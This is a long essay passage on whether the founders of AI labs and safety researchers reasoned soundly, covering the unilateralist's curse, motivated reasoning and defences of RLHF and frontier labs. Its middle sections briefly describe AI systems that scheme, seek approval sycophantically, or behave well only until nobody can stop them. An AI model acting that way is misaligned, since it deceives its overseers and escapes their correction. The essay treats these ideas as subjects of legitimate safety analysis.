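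Suppose the step's true value is −1, and the groups' errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each group then has about an 84% chance of correctly judging the step to be bad. The chance that ten groups all judge correctly is 0.84 to the tenth power, or about 18%, so there is an 82% chance that at least one goes ahead. With five groups the chance is 58%, and with one it is 16%.

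*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Bostrom and colleagues give an example close to the founders' forecast about speed. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a rich landowner, had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many others could have done the same earlier but hadn't.

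A group that knows about the curse should ask what it would mean to be the only one in favour, because other groups' refusals are evidence about a step's value. Suppose that steps of this kind are as likely to be good as bad, and that their true values vary about as much as the errors in groups' estimates. A group that estimates a step's value at +1, and knows nothing else, should expect a true value of about +0.5. If it also knows that nine other groups assessed the step and decided against it because their own estimates were negative, it should expect about −1.

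The unilateralist's curse fits the founding of AI companies only partly. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of the step doesn't depend on who takes it, but the founders denied this, since each thought their own lab would be safer. A weaker form of the curse survives, because each founder still has to estimate how safe their own lab would be and how much haste it would cause. Among people who consider starting a lab, those who go ahead will tend to be those who erred in favour of entry. But the founders also knew one another and read the same books, so their errors were not independent. If ten groups all make the same mistake, the chance that any of them goes ahead falls back to 16%, but if one does, all ten do. The founders could also learn very little from other people's staying out, because few people in 2010 or 2015 had thought about starting an AGI lab and decided against it.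 Many had never considered it, or thought AGI too remote to be worth attempting.

The curse also gives the founders some support. If one of the ten groups declines, the chance that at least one of the other nine goes ahead is still 79%. "Someone will do it anyway" can therefore be a good forecast, even though whoever does it is probably mistaken. Ngo reports that a pseudonymous researcher called Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting (having a language model write out its reasoning to get better answers) more than a year before it became widespread. He understands that she didn't publicise it because she worried about speeding up AI, but others found it and published it. With labs, though, the harm can add up, because a second and a third lab each add some haste. A founder who stays out prevents their own share of the harm even if others enter.

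*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* disputes the common idea that the curse affects any group of people who can act alone. It argues that people who know how fallible they are will act more cautiously. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that with two groups, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four groups only if it is above 1, which is as large as a typical error. Nothing in Altman's 2015 proposal to Musk suggests that he allowed for his own fallibility in this way. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and his co-authors themselves concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to act alone less often. That matters for anyone who wants a general rule, but it doesn't help a particular founder much, because the founder's own confidence remains weak evidence that the plan is good. The curse also can't show that the plan was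 bad, because the 82% comes from assuming that it was.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a similar problem for a single person comparing several plans. If three options are all truly worth zero, and you estimate each one with no bias and a standard error of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. If you choose that option, you should expect to be disappointed by that amount, since you chose it partly because you had overestimated it. Someone worried about AI in 2015 might have compared starting a lab with funding alignment research or campaigning for regulation. The lab's value was the hardest to estimate, because it depended on how rivals would react and on technology that didn't exist yet. Options like that can look best through error alone, and they disappoint most when people choose them. The correction is to move each estimate towards what such plans usually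 achieve, and to move the ones with the least evidence furthest, but OpenAI's founders had hardly any comparable plans to go by.

### Dai's broader diagnosis

Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argues that people are terrible at strategic thinking, a problem that goes well beyond a few wrong numbers. His main example is a plan by people who are now among the AI companies' harshest critics. Yudkowsky helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), under an earlier name, in 2000. It first aimed to create smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals, but gave up that assumption around 2003. By Dai's account, MIRI still planned around 2013 for a small team to build a "Friendly AI" that would transform the world, and Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or something much like it, as the builder.

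Dai expects that MIRI's supporters would defend the plan today by saying that nobody could have known then how hard alignment would be. He replies that the plan was bad even given what people knew at the time. A small team that wanted both speed and secrecy could not have had its work properly checked, and it might have had only one philosopher to catch philosophical mistakes. He points to cryptography, where researchers have published security proofs, let a whole field look for holes in them, and still learned years later that an assumption was false. Dai had told the institute in 2004 that it might do more good by drawing attention to the dangers of unsafe AI. He thinks everyone is lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas fell well short of working, because otherwise MIRI might have destroyed the world.

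One defender of MIRI replied that any project would have had these faults, including a large, democratically run international one, and that someone would eventually build the technology. This is the same argument as the case for entry, applied to a small research institute.

Dai raised the same criticism against Ngo's retrospective, saying Ngo had given too little weight to how bad people in general, and MIRI in particular, are at strategy. Ngo answered that the argument came close to a reason for doubting everything. He also thought Dai had missed a crucial difference, which was that MIRI's plan would do little harm if it failed. MIRI meant to develop a theory of what an agent is and how it reasons before anyone spent large sums on systems they didn't understand. If it succeeded, its researchers would by then be much less confused about strategy as well. Dai was not persuaded, and said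 that someone who had worked at MIRI told him it was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI some time after 2016.

The formula helps separate the two kinds of plan. A new lab starts adding to the race when it hires researchers away from its rivals and shows what its systems can do, so the harm a comes early. The benefit comes only if the lab later leads and turns out to be safer. If the founders are wrong about either, the harm remains. Most of the danger in MIRI's research plan lay in a late stage that it never reached, so Ngo seems right about the plan as it went. Dai's point about luck concerns what could have happened if the theory had seemed to work and a small, secretive team had trusted it.

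MIRI's other activities may have done more harm than its plan to build Friendly AI. According to an article Dai cites, Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel. A commenter on Dai's post thought these activities, unlike the Friendly AI plan, probably did bring AGI closer, though they also helped create the field of alignment.

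Ngo's worry about general scepticism also has some force. If people are bad at strategy, they may also be bad at deciding to stay out, and at carrying out the slowdown that Dai recommends. Scepticism favours staying out only when combined with another reason. One possible reason is that people's errors tend to favour action. Another is that a founder who waits can still enter later, while one who has entered can't undo the effect on rivals.

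### Forecasts that nobody wrote down

A critic could say that "bad forecasts" is too generous a description, because people who never made a forecast can't have made an honest error in one. A weather forecaster gives a probability and later checks how often it rained, but Altman gave Musk no estimate of how much a new lab would speed up the race.

Still, anyone who enters with the numbers in the top row of the table, and who cares only about lowering the risk, must believe that the extra haste adds less than six points, and could have said so if asked. Some of them did write forecasts about the technology. Around 2018 Amodei wrote a long document, which he never released, arguing that sheer computing power would bring most of the progress. In 2019 Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, gave colleagues a presentation that put AGI about six years away. As Ngo says, they were right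 about the direction, though AGI didn't arrive as soon as either expected. So people in this group did write down predictions about AI, but they seem to have done so much less often about how their own work would affect their competitors.

Ngo wants people who make such decisions to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and then to admit when those beliefs turn out to be wrong or say that their reasons have changed. He says that if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that Anthropic would not advance capabilities, his employees and others could have responded when the company began to advance them. He also calls the argument about computing overhang unfalsifiable in a sense, because its defenders can always imagine a world in which waiting would have made things worse. He is right about this, since an argument that no event could count against isn't much of a forecast.

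Even written forecasts would have been hard to score. If founders gave their lab a 30% chance of leading and it did lead, their estimate may still have been right. A catastrophe will happen at most once, and only one of the two risks of catastrophe will ever be tested. Measuring the added haste would require knowing how fast AI would have advanced otherwise, which nobody can observe.

Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check, told Ngo that he follows much the same policy as Christiano and Leike did, and that he should change what he does if their work made things worse. Ngo replied that he doesn't think anyone can reliably evaluate counterfactuals of that kind. If he is right, errors in the forecasts are hard to prove. This is a bigger problem for the founders, who needed to judge the same counterfactuals before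 acting, with less evidence than anyone has now. Rougher questions, such as whether large investments came years earlier than they otherwise would have, may still have answers.

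## The view that the reasoning was bent by ambition and incentives

Even if nobody can tell how AI would have developed without OpenAI, we can examine how the people who built it reasoned. Ngo does this in *What just happened?*, a post from August 2026. He says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he can't reliably weigh the consequences. He criticizes safety researchers for reasoning their way towards what they already wanted to do, and their colleagues for letting them. The researchers had set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and he thinks they mostly did the reverse.

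Ngo calls this pessimization, a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. He thinks that people who show it can't be trusted with great power, and neither can a community that fails to hold them to account. He considers safety researchers at least as ethical as other elites, and thinks they consider their effect on the world more earnestly than any other community of similar size, whereas he sees almost every ordinary capabilities researcher as following local incentives. He wants to explain how earnest people came to do so much of the work they had warned against.

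### Too many futures to choose from

Ngo bases his charge of motivated reasoning on people's freedom to choose among imagined alternatives. He thinks money, prestige and a strong wish to matter can steer that choice. People don't have to make anything up, since every future they pick may be possible.

In 2021, the year Ngo joined OpenAI, the company was working on WebGPT, a version of its language model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, giving reasons to see this as an alignment project, roughly that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the work, which led directly to ChatGPT. Another researcher, then on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, recalls telling everyone involved that this was obviously not a good reason. Schulman's argument has some merit,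 because a model that can check a source should make things up less often. But a model that knows more or reasons better also makes fewer false statements, so by the same argument nearly any improvement would count as alignment research.

The freedom grows when people justify one kind of work by saying it helps another. In Ngo's deliberately simplified history, Christiano worked directly on the hard parts of alignment before he joined OpenAI, where he worked on RLHF to prepare for that research. Amodei then scaled up language models, partly to give researchers like Christiano something to work on. Amodei's reason was good only if Christiano's was, and both depended on a later stage of research that Ngo thinks never really came.

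Such chains can also be circular. Ngo imagines Anthropic's staff deciding that they are so altruistic that the world would suffer if their company lost ground, and so they shouldn't sacrifice much to support a pause. This argument assumes that the staff are altruistic, but a willingness to make sacrifices for a pause would have been some of the best evidence that they are. Ngo thinks the community as a whole lost the ability to tell circular arguments from sound ones, though he doesn't accuse any particular person of circular reasoning.

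### Why colleagues said so little

Biased reasoning does less damage when other people point it out. Ngo thinks safety researchers rarely did, because they were afraid to criticise powerful people in public and because it was their norm to treat disagreements as honest mistakes. As a result, people might privately suspect that a colleague was fooling himself without knowing how many others did too. Altman got the benefit of the doubt for years, and to a lesser extent so did Amodei.

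Christiano is Ngo's main example of the harm. Christiano apparently opposed scaling but kept his objections inside OpenAI. Ngo can find no public criticism of the company from Christiano's years there, only an endorsement of its safety team, which Amodei ran. Christiano had argued that developers might reach AGI with methods much like existing ones, and events were supporting that argument. Ngo thinks outsiders took this as evidence for OpenAI's whole strategy, parts of which Christiano rejected. Few people criticise their employer publicly, and Ngo says that he and most alignment researchers at OpenAI did no better. He singles out Christiano because Christiano had the most influence.

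Some of the silence at DeepMind was company policy. A commenter who worked on its communications and policy from 2018 says that staff told researchers to answer questions about extinction by saying that such alarm came from science fiction and that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design. It took months of internal advocacy to soften this guidance. According to the commenter, the resistance came from middle managers, not from the top. These managers worried about reputation and didn't know enough to see that AGI might be near. Their resistance had the same effect on what the public heard as ambition would have had.

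Some colleagues objected. Scott Alexander criticised OpenAI's plan the month it launched, and others argued with their teammates in private. But Ngo counts very few public discussions of the subject before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

### Ngo at OpenAI

Ngo includes himself in the charge. He was a research engineer at DeepMind, and *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022) introduces him as an AI governance and forecasting researcher at OpenAI. He now says he joined in large part for the prestige, money and closeness to power that come with big projects. While writing his retrospective, he went back to an old post on the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies and found he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

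Ngo also remembers Altman arguing, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress in algorithms would make AI safer by using up a possible overhang of computing power. Ngo believed him. Later he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply of computing power, and he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Looking back, Ngo describes his earlier reaction as flinching away from the thought that he might have to stop believing Altman.

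Ngo describes such behaviour using a distinction that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, drew between kinds of AI system. A saint really wants what its trainers want, a sycophant seeks their approval, and a schemer uses their approval for its own purposes. Ngo places people on a spectrum between sincerity and scheming, and thinks many at OpenAI were sycophants. In his view, they avoided criticising powerful people, or even thinking cynically about them, and could easily find respectable reasons for this in arguments about distant effects.

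His confession is good evidence about him but weaker evidence about everyone else. He expects that most people who joined OpenAI before him cared less about prestige, though he thinks similar feelings warped their decisions. Former members of a group also have their own reasons to describe it harshly. One commenter told Ngo that his contrarian posts had won him much approval, so he too might be following incentives. Ngo had already granted part of this, saying that readers should be more sceptical of him because he argues for integrity while holding prestige and money he got from OpenAI. He also asks for little credit for leaving, since he left mainly because OpenAI dissolved the team he worked with and he would have had much less freedom in his research if he had stayed.

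### Jumping down the slippery slope

Ngo uses the phrase "jumping down the slippery slope" for people who think an outcome is so inevitable that their own contribution hardly matters, and then become a major force in bringing it about sooner. His central example is Altman's 2015 email to Musk, in which Altman reasoned that nobody could stop AI and then proposed a crash programme to build it.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is another example. The foundation gave $30 million, equal to 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. But Ngo cites a report that only $133 million of the pledges ever arrived. If that figure is right, the foundation supplied more than a fifth of OpenAI's charitable funding, though it had meant to add only a little to a large project.

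Reasoning about one's own small effect works well in a big market, where one more buyer doesn't change the price. It works badly in a field with very few people, and Ngo points out that hardly anyone took AGI seriously at the time. One person's decision could therefore change what several others did.

Ngo sees some truth in the belief that the technology was inevitable. Karen Hao argued in *Empire of AI* that systems like OpenAI's could only have come from OpenAI. Ngo disagrees, because computing power was getting cheaper anyway. A person can therefore be right that a technology is coming and still go wrong by ignoring how much sooner their help will bring it.

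One reader of Ngo's series thought he was too kind to Altman, and saw the 2015 email as a bid for power rather than an error. If so, the argument from inevitability was meant to persuade Musk, and Altman didn't need it himself. Ngo's description covers both deliberate deception and self-deception, since he says that people deceived themselves and others. But the two call for different precautions, because outsiders can protect themselves against a schemer by distrusting him, while a person who is deceiving himself also has to distrust his own sense of being sincere.

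### How the bias enters the moral method and the forecasts

Ngo's view connects the other two more than it competes with them. Deciding by expected good leaves room for bias, which then distorts the forecasts. A founder who decides this way relies on a handful of estimates that nobody can check, while a founder who accepts a rule against entry has much less to adjust.

Small distortions in the estimates are enough to reverse the answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful outsider gives a new lab a 25% chance of leading. The outsider puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if another developer leads and 20% if the new lab does, and thinks the faster race adds four percentage points to the risk. By the formula from the previous section, the net benefit is 0.25 × 0.10 − 0.04 = −0.015, so entry raises the chance of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points.

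If the founder shifts three of the numbers by a fifth each, always in the convenient direction, the chance of leading becomes 30%, the risk if the newcomer leads becomes 16%, and the risk added by haste becomes 3.2 percentage points. The net benefit is now 0.30 × 0.14 − 0.032, so entry lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Nobody could call any of the three changes dishonest, because the quantities can't be measured that closely. But since all three favour entry, they add up instead of partly cancelling, as random errors would.

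A set of over-optimistic estimates does not prove ambition or greed, because the unilateralist's curse and the optimizer's curse can produce the same result among unbiased people. Someone who made an honest mistake should be willing to drop an estimate when later evidence goes against it, while someone who wanted the conclusion is more likely to keep that conclusion and find another argument for it.

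Yudkowsky's warning about corrupted hardware attributed this kind of self-deception to evolution. Ngo adds the influence of a person's surroundings, such as pay, status, a persuasive boss and colleagues who don't object. These can distort judgment even in someone who has read the warning, as most people in this dispute probably had.

### Beliefs that drift towards what pays

Jan Kulveit, who works at the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, accepts much of Ngo's history in the thread under *What just happened?*, but thinks Ngo underestimates how hard it is to behave better. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed letting language models write out their thinking, as well as why the models were weak at carrying out tasks on their own and how to fix that. They saw these as easy ways to make AI more capable, so they published nothing about them and went back to theory. Kulveit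 says people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. He thinks that if the group had pursued these ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. The actual group had trouble keeping staff and raising money until 2025, though its funding has since improved.

Kulveit says that human beings want status, money, power and sex, and don't cleanly separate what they want from what they believe. When someone could earn a great deal at an AI company, he thinks their beliefs shift until the work seems acceptable or even helpful, and that they rarely make a knowing decision to help kill everyone for money. He thinks this goes deeper than finding arguments for a conclusion, and describes an "epistemic distortion field" that shifts even beliefs people never put into words. He doesn't think intelligence protects anyone, because clever people produce cleverer justifications.

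If that is right, sincerity is weak evidence that a researcher's reasoning is unbiased, because someone whose beliefs have drifted still means what they say. Outsiders can't easily measure the drift either. They might compare people who joined AI companies with similar people who didn't, and see whether the first group became less worried, but people who were less worried to begin with are also more likely to join.

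Kulveit would rather see incentives that reward the right behaviour than have people rely on heroic self-denial. In his experience, people who let the fear of doom overrule all their other motives end up with something like an internal dictatorship. He compares them to people who avoid sex because they are afraid of hell, and thinks this is a bad state of mind for conceptual research.

Several people found this too pessimistic. One said he could probably earn ten times his income by working on capabilities, but he would much rather not die. He thought that anyone who considers such a job without feeling this way is probably looking for an excuse. Another pointed out that most people don't work at an AI lab. Ngo replied that he wasn't trying to change most people. He wanted a few leaders to do this well, which would make it easier for others, and he was willing for the community to stay small.

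Kulveit also argued that the community tends to honour people who made the mistake of joining an AI lab and then left, and to overlook those who never joined. One of Ngo's examples of integrity is Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI, left, and then warned the public about it. If Kokotajlo had been even more principled, he would never have joined, and hardly anyone would have heard of him. Ngo's own readers pay attention to him partly because he worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Ngo partly agrees, saying that his time at OpenAI was useful mainly because it taught him to deal with people who act in bad faith, but that most alignment researchers there became worse at this.

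### How could anyone prove it?

Lukas, a commenter who thinks the alignment community has done more good than harm, said that the people Ngo criticises knew that shortening the time available was bad in itself but believed the benefits could outweigh the harm. He argued that Ngo could show they failed by their own standards only by estimating the harm and comparing it with those benefits. Ngo answered that he was mainly objecting to the amount of rationalisation.

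Lukas replied that Ngo could show this in two ways. He could weigh the harms against the benefits and show that anyone thinking clearly would have seen that the harms were greater. Or he could show that people's arguments were so bad, or changed so much over time, that rationalisation explains them better than an honest attempt to get the answer right. Ngo gave up on the first approach because the defence relies on counterfactuals that are very hard to evaluate. He relies instead on the arguments themselves, which he says are often vague about which alternative they assume and don't change when they should.

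Ngo's strongest example is Altman, who argued that AI should advance quickly to use up spare computing power, then sought money to make far more computing power. Altman might have changed his mind, but then he should have explained why to his staff, and Ngo doesn't mention him doing so.

Ngo also points to a claim that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic then built large language models and added reinforcement learning to them, which Ngo takes as significant evidence that the claim was insincere. That seems too strong, because a person could fear a system that learns everything from rewards and still accept a modest amount of such training at the end. It also isn't clear that the same people made the claim and did the training.

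Ngo's point about overhangs has the same problem. The overhang argument assumes that something else will hold progress back. But safety-minded people have also worked on visas for AI researchers or talked about starting a Europe-wide project, and a fund run by people with roots in AI safety put $400 million into easing a bottleneck in chip production. Ngo says the limiting factor always seems to be whatever no safety person has yet decided to work on. This is a damaging description of the group, but it doesn't show that any of them was rationalising, because each could have a consistent position and disagree with the others.

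The original version of Christiano's defence of his work on RLHF did not mention ChatGPT. Ngo thinks that, whatever RLHF's true effect, a neutral review by someone who had published striking results for the method would have discussed its most famous product. Lukas was not persuaded that this showed rationalisation. Another commenter noted that Christiano left OpenAI for a small organisation doing alignment theory, which is an odd choice for someone drawn to large-scale influence. Ngo answered that a few years at a leading company bring most of its rewards, so leaving fits his account too. But if his account fits both staying and leaving, neither choice is much evidence for it.

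Ngo has changed his mind on some points. His post originally contrasted people who held back dangerous ideas with Amodei, who he said wouldn't hold back even a paper on scaling laws, which showed how models improve with size and computing power. Ngo had inferred this from Amodei's position as the senior author. He retracted the claim after one commenter produced evidence that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months and another said they had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo also learned that Yudkowsky had praised a follow-up to the first RLHF paper because its researchers had foreseen that the method would break down if pushed too hard, and then measured how far it could go. This moved Ngo a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time. His mistake about Amodei had suited his argument, which suggests that people who infer others' motives can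 also be biased.

### Did they achieve the opposite?

The word "pessimization" caused a separate argument. A commenter called Tom said it was unclear whether safety researchers had made the world worse overall, but he thought they had plausibly failed to advance alignment relative to capabilities. He thought that if they had all refused to do capabilities work, alignment would be further along at today's level of capability.

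The reply was that achieving less than you might have is different from achieving the opposite. Effective altruists would have done more for farm animals if none of them had switched to worrying about the long-term future, but nobody says they made animals worse off. On this reading, people pessimize a goal only if it would have gone better without them, and the person replying believed alignment is further along than it would be if the safety community had never existed. Sam Marks of Anthropic likewise wants the good his predecessors did counted before he accepts that they made things worse. Tom answered that moving from farm animals to another cause looks less suspicious than moving from alignment research to giving power to "the good guys, aka ourselves".

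Ngo has explained elsewhere that by "pessimization" he means pushing in the wrong direction, not reaching the worst possible result. But judging the direction requires a baseline, which is the counterfactual he says nobody can reliably evaluate. This weakens his argument, because he can't be much more confident that the community pessimized its goal than he is about what would have happened otherwise. He has said he wants to define the mechanisms of pessimization more formally, and that failing to do so should count heavily against the idea.

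### Other explanations for the same conduct

One commenter thought Ngo blamed motivated reasoning for too much that ordinary disagreement could explain. People in poorly understood fields like alignment disagree deeply about strategy, even when neither side is especially biased. For example, someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment research will worry less about making those systems more capable.

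Another suggested explanation is a selection effect. Competitive fields tend to promote people who want power, so the best-known people in AI safety may be unusually ambitious even if most researchers are not. In that case, we can infer little about the rest from Ngo's evidence, which is mostly about famous people.

A third explanation is that many safety researchers like AI. The community around LessWrong grew out of transhumanism, a movement that hopes to improve human beings through technology, and some of its founders hoped that a superintelligence would cure death. People with that background may be delighted by a new capability before they think about its dangers. The commenter who proposed this explanation contrasted them with AI ethics researchers, who also want influence but mostly dislike the technology and don't advance it by accident. Someone who knew Amodei when he was getting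 interested in machine learning remembers him staying up late to code and saying that he might be really good at it. A person with that enthusiasm can also be sincere about the danger, but he will find it easier to believe that safety requires him to build large models.

### Rules, virtues and economics

Firm rules or good character might leave less room for self-deception than reasoning from consequences, though commenters on Ngo's series objected that people can also choose convenient rules or a convenient idea of integrity. One reply was that rules are harder to change once a community has adopted them. Someone who breaks a well-known rule has to explain why. But a consequentialist who opposed AI companies last year and works for one now can say that the evidence changed, and neither he nor his friends may be able to tell whether that is the real reason.

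Another commenter thought that fear of rationalisation should push people in the opposite direction from Ngo's. On this view, people who distrust their own judgment should prefer procedures that others can check, such as standard economics, the textbook theory of rational choice or rules as explicit as a legal code. Appeals to virtue are harder to check, because people disagree about which traits are virtues and how much each one counts. The commenter compared the preference for checkable procedures to the practice of Calvinists, who believed that human nature was thoroughly corrupt and therefore read the Bible systematically and literally. Ngo instead blames economists' habits of thought, especially reasoning about small individual effects, for much of what went wrong. The commenter concluded that at least one of them, Ngo or the commenter, might have the direction wrong.

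Standard methods make one kind of cheating harder, since a founder who has agreed to use a formula can't quietly switch to a different argument when the answer is unwelcome. But economists can usually take their inputs from prices and quantities that others can look up, while the founders of AI companies had to supply their own. Someone who shifts each input by a fifth can bias the result even if every step of the calculation is correct.

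## The view that the decisions were sound

People can want a conclusion badly and still be right. Most of the people Ngo criticises think they were right, and several have publicly explained why. They don't all defend the same decisions, and some accept much of the criticism of what the others did.

### Two researchers from OpenAI

Paul Christiano published his justification for RLHF in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to act in ways they judged good. He expected basic versions of this to fail eventually, because people can't judge every consequence and because a system might behave well only until nobody could stop it. But the remedies he had in mind also relied on expensive human judgments. Before 2017, he said, most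 machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on such judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in its deeper difficulties. He developed RLHF so that work on the remedies could begin.

Sam Marks of Anthropic thinks this was the right order. One of the remedies is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. In the thread under *What just happened?*, Marks says that if debate seemed to work, researchers who had never tried RLHF couldn't tell whether the arguing had helped or whether the human judgments alone explained the result. Ngo answers that asking whether a method works teaches people very little, and that he would rather they studied debate the way Darwin studied beetles. They disagree about how science advances, and a sincere researcher could take either side.

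Replying to critics of his justification, Christiano conceded that the methods he wanted to build on top of RLHF mostly hadn't worked on models the size of GPT-3, and that he had misjudged the model size they needed by a factor of about a hundred. He therefore thought the most convincing argument against his work was that he could have waited for others to do RLHF and meanwhile studied approaches suited to small models. He also said the main case for harm was against safety people who helped to train large language models, not against RLHF. His defence therefore doesn't cover the scaling that Amodei led.

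Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI employee who worked on WebGPT, published a partial defence of the company in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. Altman had read a draft. Hilton acknowledged that most of OpenAI's researchers worked on capabilities, and he thought the company should do more on alignment. But he denied that its leaders dismissed the risk of extinction or were unaware of race dynamics. He thought they disagreed with their critics largely about facts. In his view, they expected AI to advance more gradually, had more hope that experiments on capable systems would solve alignment, and worried more about malicious people building AGI. He expected them to change their minds if the evidence became clear enough. If he had to choose between speeding up and slowing down OpenAI's capabilities work, he would have guessed slowing down, though he was very unsure.

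Hilton defended the good faith of the people in charge, which is a weaker claim than saying they chose well. If they acted in good faith but were wrong about the facts, OpenAI is a case of bad forecasting.

### Why Anthropic wanted to be at the frontier

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic says that a major reason it exists is that researchers need to study safety on frontier systems. It argues that the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. These include debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a set of written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only people with access to them will be able to prove it.

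That last reason matters because Anthropic doesn't claim to know how hard alignment is. The company says that if existing methods are nearly enough, less depends on what it does. If alignment is hard but possible, it hopes to find methods that others can use. If alignment is impossible, it sees its job as collecting the evidence and "sound[ing] the alarm" so that governments and others can stop the development of dangerous systems.

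Anthropic admits in the essay that this plan could do harm. It says that it must avoid research that speeds up the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It says it generally doesn't publish capabilities research, and that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research rather than releasing it. It also counts RLHF as safety research, arguing that its later methods built on RLHF, that more honest models can help with alignment work, and that companies may invest more in safety if they see that alignment makes models more valuable.

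The company doesn't say how far behind the frontier is too far. *The Checklist*, a plan by an Anthropic safety researcher, shows why that is hard for people inside the company to answer. It warns that safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology", and that Anthropic could lose this access by running short of computing power, botching a large training run, or missing a string of small improvements. If so, safety researchers have a reason to want almost every capabilities project at their company to succeed. Some of them may need that, but they can't tell from this argument when to stop.

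Matuschak, in notes titled *Anthropic*, made a different complaint, that the essay discussed neither the incentives that would push the founders, funders and employees to accelerate nor how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs. Both omissions concern *a*, the added haste in the formula for entry. Anthropic did consider that its own research might speed up the release of dangerous systems, but that is only part of the added haste, because a new lab also changes what its rivals do.

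In 2023 Anthropic mostly based its case on what researchers need. In a later statement, which kouteiheika quoted on the forum Hacker News in December 2025 to mock it, the company focuses on who would otherwise lead AI development. It calls its position a "calculated bet" and argues that since others will probably build powerful AI anyway, careful companies should be among the leaders and should not "cede that ground" to developers who care less.

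Anthropic gave its newest account in October 2026, in the prospectus that a US company must file before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Anthropic had similarly said in June that it would pause only if its rivals verifiably did the same, according to the newsletter article *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

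This follows from the bet, since a careful lab that stops alone gives up the place at the frontier that justified founding it. But it also means that growing danger gives the lab no reason to stop alone. If systems become twice as dangerous whoever builds them, the gap between the careful lab and the others may grow too, which would strengthen the argument for continuing.

### Could things have gone worse?

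Marks wrote the most detailed reply to Ngo from someone whose own job is at stake. He was "nodding along" as he read Ngo's account of what Christiano chose to work on, because he would have done the same. He promised not to argue that this time will be different. His case therefore depends on whether Christiano, Leike and the others made things worse.

He accepts that they helped to sell AI. He thinks it "basically inevitable" that progress in alignment speeds up commercial use, since many of the faults customers notice are alignment failures. He adds that customers buy models more for their intelligence than for their good behaviour. Since any useful alignment work would have had this drawback, he doesn't think the drawback alone settles whether the work was worth doing.

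Marks illustrates the benefits by describing how today's AI could have been worse. Current models could cause "a large amount of havoc" and mostly don't, largely because they refrain. They write out something close to their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor, when they might have had no readable reasoning. They are also somewhat useful for work that nobody can score automatically, such as investigating why another AI system misbehaved, when they could have been superb at making money and useless for such work. Marks thinks all this is due in large part to building AI out of language models, which he considers safer than what developers might otherwise have done.

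*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a colleague's document adapted for the public, offers some support for this view. The author considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but, as the title indicates, doesn't expect that to last without further work.

Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than people expected, but thinks that the community mostly "got lucky". Marks grants that there has been plenty of luck. To defend his predecessors, he also has to show that they brought about the present conditions he lists. This is hard to show for readable reasoning, which comes with language models in general. If Ngo is right that cheaper computing power would have brought language models anyway, readable reasoning would probably have come with them, and nobody at OpenAI can take much credit for it.

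Another commenter doubted that worse-behaved models of equal power were a realistic alternative, because a company that released them would face lawsuits, arrests and regulation. It would have to align each model before it could sell it and fund the next. Without the alignment researchers, then, we would more likely have weaker AI that behaves about as well as today's. That seems right for faults that customers notice, but less convincing for a fault such as reasoning that nobody can read, because a product can sell well despite it.

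Marks does not rely on the overhang arguments. He called them "bad or half-baked in retrospect" and credited Ngo with showing why. Many safety people now expect that software improvements alone could let AI systems rapidly improve their successors. If they are right, using up the spare hardware early doesn't prevent a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

Others in the thread thought a more careful version of the argument holds. Starting early does bring every capability sooner, they said, but each one arrives when the world has less computing power, so progress from that point is slower. Months near the dangerous level are more valuable than earlier ones, because by then researchers have realistic systems to study and politicians pay attention. Progress would be slower even in a jump driven by software, since the software would have fewer chips to run on. The argument's weakness is that impressive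 AI also attracts money for chips. One reply was that the jump now looks likely to come while hardware spending is growing fastest, which would be about the worst possible timing.

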